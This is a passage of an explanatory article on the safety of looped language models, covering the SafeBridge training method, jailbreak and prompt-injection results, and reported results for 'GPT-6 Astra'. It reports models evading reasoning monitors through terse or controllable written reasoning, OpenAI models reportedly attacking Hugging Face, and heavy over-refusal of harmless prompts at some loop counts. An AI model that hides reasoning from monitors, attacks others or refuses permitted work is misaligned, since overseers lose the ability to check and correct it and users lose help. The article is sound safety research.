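| 16 | 0.568 | 0.531 |
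| 32 | 0.570 | 0.532 |

With one loop, the random-loop version refused harmful and harmless prompts at almost the same rate. With four or more, it separated them slightly less well than the version with standard training. So random-loop training made Huginn refuse more often at low loop counts, but at four or more loops it did not improve discrimination the way it did in Ouro. With one loop, Huginn can't solve any school mathematics problems, and it may extract too little information from a request to do anything but refuse.

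### How SafeBridge works

Wang and colleagues also tried to cover every loop count in training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model two answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Averaging the training signal over all four loops worked no better than applying it to the last loop alone. On the smaller model, overall attack success was 21.9% with averaging and 21.1% with the last loop alone.

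This doesn't contradict the results of random-loop training, which also didn't reduce harmful compliance on Ouro more than standard training did. Its benefit was fewer refusals of harmless prompts, a measure Wang and colleagues don't report for their averaged version. The preference data may also be a problem. In 32,656 of the 73,907 pairs, both answers are unsafe, so a model can meet the training objective by making an unsafe answer more likely.

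Their own method, SafeBridge, changes both the model and the training signal. It first gives each loop its own small adjustments. After layer k in loop d, the model computes

z(d, k) = u(d, k) ⊙ [1 + tanh(a(d, k))] + b(d, k)

Here u is the layer's normal output, a and b are learned lists of numbers for that layer and loop, ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number, and tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. The model can scale each number in u by a factor between 0 and 2 and then shift it. If u is 2, tanh(a) is −0.5 and b is 0.1, the result is 2 × (1 − 0.5) + 0.1 = 1.1. The adjustments apply to loops two to four and let the same layers behave differently in each. They add about 0.02% to the number of weights, along with the bridge.

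The bridge copies the state from the end of the second loop into the end of a later one:

h(d) = Norm[z(d) + tanh(v(d)) ⊙ h(2)]

Here z(d) is the output of loop d's last layer, v(d) is a learned gate, and Norm rescales the result. The copy goes to loops three and four in the smaller model and only to loop three in the larger one. The gate starts at zero, so the bridge has no effect until training changes the gate's value.

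This link carries an earlier state forward, past the processing in between, much like a skip connection in a ResNet, so it isn't feedback. Any benefit from it suggests that later loops can lose something useful from an earlier state, and doesn't support the idea that sending later information back improves safety judgments. Wang and colleagues chose the second loop because the model behaved more safely there, but after ordinary safety training the model also refused more harmless XSTest prompts at two loops than at any other loop count.

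### A loss weighted to the weakest loop

SafeBridge's training signal uses a safety label for each answer as well as the preference between the two. For an answer y after loop d, r(d, y) is the change in the log-probability of that answer compared with a frozen copy of the model. The signed score is

q(d, y) = s × 0.1 × r(d, y)

where s is +1 for a safe answer and −1 for an unsafe one. A high score means that training has made a safe answer more likely or an unsafe one less likely. The safety penalty is

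c(d, y) = log(1 + e^(1 − q(d, y)))

At the start of training, q is 0 and the penalty is 1.31. If the log-probability of an unsafe answer falls by 20, q rises to 2 and the penalty drops to 0.31. When both answers in a pair are unsafe, the penalty lowers the probability of both, which the preference signal alone can't do.

With y⁺ for the preferred answer, y⁻ for the other and σ for the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, the preference error and the total error for each loop are

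p(d) = −log σ(0.1 × [r(d, y⁺) − r(d, y⁻)])

ℓ(d) = 0.15 × p(d) + 0.85 × [c(d, y⁺) + c(d, y⁻)]

To give more weight to the loop with the largest error, SafeBridge uses a smooth version of the maximum over loops two to four:

SM(w) = 0.1 × log[(e^(w(2)/0.1) + e^(w(3)/0.1) + e^(w(4)/0.1)) / 3]

Suppose the errors are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Their ordinary average is 0.47, while SM gives 0.79, and more than 99% of its training pressure falls on the fourth loop. SafeBridge applies SM separately to the preference error and to the two safety penalties, then combines the results with the same 0.15 and 0.85 weights to get E. It also computes U, the ordinary average of ℓ(d), so that the other loops still receive some training. A last term, F, penalises any fall in q from one loop to the next by averaging

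0.1 × log(1 + e^((q(d, y) − q(d+1, y)) / 0.1))

over both answers and both steps between loops. The complete loss is

½ × (E + U) + 0.25 × F

### What SafeBridge achieves

Averaged over all 192 settings, attack success fell from 50.44% on the released smaller model to 4.56% after SafeBridge training, and from 65.66% to 9.85% on the larger one. The lowest rates from other training methods were 20.85% and 44.30%. With four loops, the SafeBridge models also scored slightly higher than the released models on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming, though most of that gain came from the earlier training on example answers.

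SafeBridge's protection varies with the number of loops. It doesn't train the first loop's output directly, and with one loop, disguised prompts succeeded 12.1% of the time on the smaller model and 14.1% on the larger one. With two loops, they succeeded 1.0% of the time on the smaller model, but it refused 51.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 7.6% for the released model. Four loops gave a much better balance between blocking attacks and answering harmless prompts. Attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time, and the model refused 6.0% of the XSTest prompts (10.0% for the released model) and 14.1% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts (10.1% for the released model).

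Wang and colleagues tested what each part contributes by retraining the smaller model without that part and attacking the retrained model on JailbreakBench. The last column of the table shows how often the same attack drew a safe answer at one loop count and a harmful answer with one more loop, starting from two loops. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Mean attack success | Worst loop count | Worst single setting | Safe, then harmful |
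|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SafeBridge | 4.40 | 11.92 | 24.00 | 1.83 |
| Without per-loop adjustments | 15.35 | 25.25 | 59.00 | 3.17 |
| Without the bridge | 7.69 | 15.83 | 31.00 | 7.17 |
| Without safety penalties | 20.83 | 29.67 | 47.00 | 4.08 |
| Without E | 6.75 | 18.42 | 29.00 | 2.46 |
| Without U | 9.13 | 15.33 | 27.00 | 6.17 |
| Without F | 5.19 | 13.83 | 33.00 | 3.29 |

Removing the safety penalties raises mean attack success the most, followed by removing the per-loop adjustments. Removing the bridge adds only about three points to the mean, but it nearly quadruples the rate at which an extra loop turns a safe answer into a harmful one. Apparently the bridge mainly stops later loops from undoing a refusal. Wang and colleagues don't report how often these reduced versions refuse harmless prompts, so some parts may lower attack success partly by making the model refuse more prompts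 of every kind.

### Attacks rebuilt against the defended model

Wang and colleagues made 48 sets of attacks for each model size and reused them on every trained version instead of rebuilding them against SafeBridge. The 4.56% figure therefore measures how well existing attacks carry over to SafeBridge, not how hard it is to find new ones.

The difference could be large. On the larger model, ordinary training on example answers barely changed AutoDAN's success at the targeted loop counts (51.6% before and 50.9% after) but nearly halved GCG's, from 81.8% to 43.4%. Both should have fallen if the model had become generally harder to attack, so GCG's prompts probably stopped fitting the changed weights. SafeBridge alters the computation after every layer in three of the four loops, so old prompts may fit it even less well. Its lead over the other training methods is more meaningful than its lead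 over the released model, since all the trained versions were tested with reused attacks, but poorly fitting prompts could inflate that lead too.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, distinguishes two kinds of test. Attacks held back from training show whether a defence generalises, while new attacks on the defended model show whether attackers can still get past it. Defences often fail the second kind of test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) adapted strong attacks to 12 published defences for language models, and all 12 failed. Feedback networks for images raised the same doubt about whether a defence can withstand new attacks.

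Random-loop training has been tested even less, with two fixed templates and no search for new prompts. For both methods, researchers could rerun the searches against the trained model at each loop count. They could also search for a single prompt that works at all four loop counts, as researchers have done with image networks with several exits. In the *NEO-KD* experiments on small photographs, a network trained to resist attacks averaged 45.9% accuracy across its exits against the most damaging of several single-exit attacks, and 40.0% against an attack on all the exits together.

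## GPT-6 Astra, a large model reported to use recurrent depth

The looped models tested for safety so far are small, so their results may not hold for the much larger models most people use. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, would be a far larger looped model if press reports about its design are right. It handles both harmful and harmless requests better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI changed so much else between the two models that the improvement is almost no evidence about the effect of looping.

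### What is known about the design

The Information first reported on the technique in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, about two days before the model's release. According to Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...* (2026), the technique is recurrent depth, which OpenAI reportedly uses in only part of the network. The LessWrong essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) says The Information compared the design to Huginn's.

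OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the computational depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means the longest chain of operations that must run one after another. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues also said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which would imply that Astra does loop. But Pachocki didn't mention loops in his own statement. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, noted on 9 September that looping had not been officially confirmed, though he thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of it.

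The comparison with GPT-4 doesn't show whether the model reuses its layers or how many times. Suppose GPT-4 had 100 layers (OpenAI has never published the number). A model within a factor of two of that depth could have 50 to 200 layers of computation. A total of 200 could come from 50 layers run four times, 100 run twice, or 200 run once. The LessWrong essay guesses three or four loops.

At the time of the release, OpenAI had not said how many layers Astra has, which of them repeat, or whether the loop count can change after training. Pachocki promised more details later. His statement also doesn't make clear whether the depth is for one token or a whole reply. The two can differ. Geiping and colleagues describe a memory-saving option for Huginn that lets early loops at one token use the results of later loops at previous tokens. With that option, the chain of hidden computation grows with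 the length of the text, even if each token gets only a few loops.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. This could be because the model does more computation in its hidden states, or because it makes fewer mistakes and has less to correct.

### The safety results

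The results most relevant to ambiguous requests are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI reports significant gains on every set of difficult conversations it tested about self-harm and violence, in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent but the whole conversation can. For instance, a user might ask about a neighbour's daily routine, mention a grudge several messages later, and then ask an innocent-sounding question about locks. Unlike the lone question about a locked phone, these conversations contain the information needed to resolve the ambiguity, but the model has to put it together.

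Astra also handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and was more helpful with legitimate ones. OpenAI calls this a Pareto improvement, meaning a gain on one measure without a loss on the other. Blanket refusal can't explain both gains, though it could explain Ouro's results, because Ouro's developers tested only harmful prompts. However, OpenAI built its main set of difficult prompts around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. A new model would probably score somewhat better on such prompts by chance alone, as with pictures chosen because one network got them wrong.

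OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity tests using jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison on OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks is biased towards Astra, because attacker models wrote those prompts to get past earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data. Those prompts test whether the training generalises, but the older models are still at a disadvantage.

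A second test is more convincing because the attackers could adapt to each model's answers over several turns. A model passed only if it resisted every one of a set number of attempts. This is demanding because a model that resists 95% of independent attempts would resist ten in a row only about 60% of the time. Astra again did better than earlier models, against attackers quite different from those in its training.

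Astra also better resisted prompt injection, in which a web page or document contains instructions meant to divert the model from the user's task. In OpenAI's automated tests, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests measure whether a model follows the right instructions more than whether it recognises a harmful request.

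### Why looping can't take the credit

OpenAI tested Astra on difficult prompts and jailbreaks without the external safeguards used in deployment, so the gains on those tests come from the model itself. Looping is one of several possible causes, but safety training is a more obvious one. OpenAI used new methods to train Astra against jailbreaks and believes that they explain its high refusal rates. It also changed the mix of pretraining data and how answers were graded in later training. OpenAI also trained Astra on many examples of how its rules apply in practice, including how to respond to signs of mental health problems, which could account for some of the gain on conversations about self-harm.

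Astra is also far more capable in general. Raschka cites its score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of logic puzzles and generalisation on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. A model that is better at connecting information should be better at noticing that a grudge and a question about locks are related. Raschka credits Astra's performance mainly to better training methods and data, and thinks looping may have helped a little.

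Written reasoning is another possible cause. Like GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra reasons in writing before it answers, and it can use that text instead of loops to collect hints from separate messages. Any difference between the two models' results could therefore come partly from how well each reasons in writing.

Results from small looped models don't show whether looping makes a model more or less safe. Ouro generally gave fewer harmful answers to plain requests with more loops, but tuned attacks on its smaller base model succeeded more often with four loops than with two. Looping might have made Astra easier to jailbreak, with the new safety training more than offsetting this.

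### A comparison that would separate the causes

To measure the effect of looping, OpenAI would need versions of the model with and without loops, each with the old and the new safety training. Suppose these four versions handled the following shares of difficult requests correctly:

| Design | Old safety training | New safety training |
|---|---|---|
| No loops | 60% | 85% |
| Loops | 62% | 92% |

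In this invented example, looping adds 2 percentage points with the old training and 7 with the new. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra is like comparing 60% with 92%. The 32-point difference shows that the changes helped overall, but not how much each contributed. The real comparison is harder still because data and general capability also changed.

The versions would also need to match in computation. Raschka describes one way to do this, from a September 2026 study called *SMELT*. Its looped model runs the middle half of its layers twice, with smaller hidden states to offset the extra computation and added weights elsewhere to restore the total number of weights. *SMELT* estimates that the looped design needs 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well. This result is more favourable to looping than the matched comparisons for Ouro, but it concerns text prediction,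 not safety.

A safety version of this experiment would give both designs the same data, the same safety training and the same limit on written reasoning. Researchers would test them on matched harmful and harmless requests, on conversations that reveal intent gradually, and on new attacks built against each model. They should also repeat the tests with written reasoning switched off, which OpenAI can already do with Astra internally. If looping helps a model combine hints, the looped model's advantage should be larger without written reasoning, because looping is then its only way to pass conclusions back to its early layers.

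If Astra's design allows it to run with fewer loops, testing it that way would take less compute than training a second Astra for comparison. But Astra would have learned to rely on its normal loop count, as Ouro did, so the test would probably exaggerate the benefit of looping. Training matched models at several smaller sizes would be more practical than training a second Astra, and would show whether the effect grows or shrinks with size.

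### Reasoning that people can't read

Even if looping improves safety judgments, it could make them harder to check. Developers use monitors, often other language models, to read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that this kind of text was one of the only ways to work out how OpenAI models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Reasoning in hidden states leaves no comparable record. In the conversation about the neighbour, written reasoning might show whether the model had noticed the grudge, which a refusal alone wouldn't.

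A looped model can still write out its reasoning, and Astra does. But OpenAI found that monitors reading only this text were generally worse at detecting Astra's behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra tends to write less and often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, but it persisted in a few tests. Monitors that saw only the model's actions and answers did better with Astra than with its predecessor.

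Astra also has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over the form of its written reasoning, which makes that reasoning less trustworthy as evidence. In one set of tests, users asked for the reasoning in a particular form, such as lowercase letters only. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture don't explain this increase in control, but that statement doesn't cover the shorter reasoning. The company also found that control rose along with the ability to solve tasks without written reasoning. Evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks Astra can manage this way may have become about ten times longer.

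Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says it is unclear why Astra's reasoning is less informative, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Raschka offers the simpler explanation that a more capable model makes fewer false starts and so writes less. He notes that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than GPT-5.6 Sol, uses 80% more tokens for similar performance, and he doubts that using fewer tokens makes Sol much less interpretable. Both explanations fit the published results, and telling them apart would again require a matched model without loops.

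### Opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth measures how many operations a model can perform in sequence without passing its information through readable text. More precisely, it is the length of the longest chain of computation that contains no such text. Redwood Research takes the idea from a 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and others. For an ordinary transformer, it estimates the depth as roughly

layers × (4 × log2(w) + log2(n) + 17)

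where w is the number of values in each hidden state, n is the number of tokens in the text, and both logarithms are rounded up. With 60 layers, 8,192 values and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Running the same layers twice doubles it to 10,320, exactly what 120 separate layers would give.

A written token ends the chain, so written reasoning can run to thousands of tokens without increasing this depth. Latent steps, including those in guard models that reason in hidden states, extend the chain. In a full-bandwidth transformer, which feeds each token's final hidden state into the next, 1,000 tokens could raise the depth from 5,160 to about 5 million.

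The usual reply to concerns about looping is that an ordinary network of equal depth is just as hard to monitor. The LessWrong essay compares 32 layers looped twice with 64 separate layers and finds no reason to expect the looped model to be harder to monitor. It might even be slightly easier, because reusing the same weights limits what the model can compute. Some looped models can also be inspected between loops. Ouro, for example, was trained to predict text after every loop, so a developer can decode its most likely next word at each stage, though only that one word and not a line of reasoning.

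The reply is right about two models of equal depth, but much of the concern is about how easily developers could make a model deeper later. A looped network may need only a higher loop setting and a little more training, whereas an ordinary network needs new layers. Huginn, for example, could make use of twice as many loops as it averaged in training. Ryan Greenblatt, whom the essay quotes, notes that Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra had such a setting and OpenAI currently kept it low. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't.

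However, adding more loops may not be worthwhile. Ouro got worse on many tasks with more than four loops, and Loopie, a looped model with 20 billion weights, uses only two. The essay cites this as a reason to worry less about models with hundreds of loops, but leaves the question open.

Even a modest increase in depth could matter. The essay cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can do without written reasoning. If that held throughout, doubling the layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The estimate is uncertain, and repeated layers probably add less than separate ones. Still, it suggests that staying within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth is only limited reassurance, whether the depth comes from loops or ordinary layers. Redwood Research wants AI companies to disclose such information about their architectures, and a company can calculate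 the depth before it starts training.
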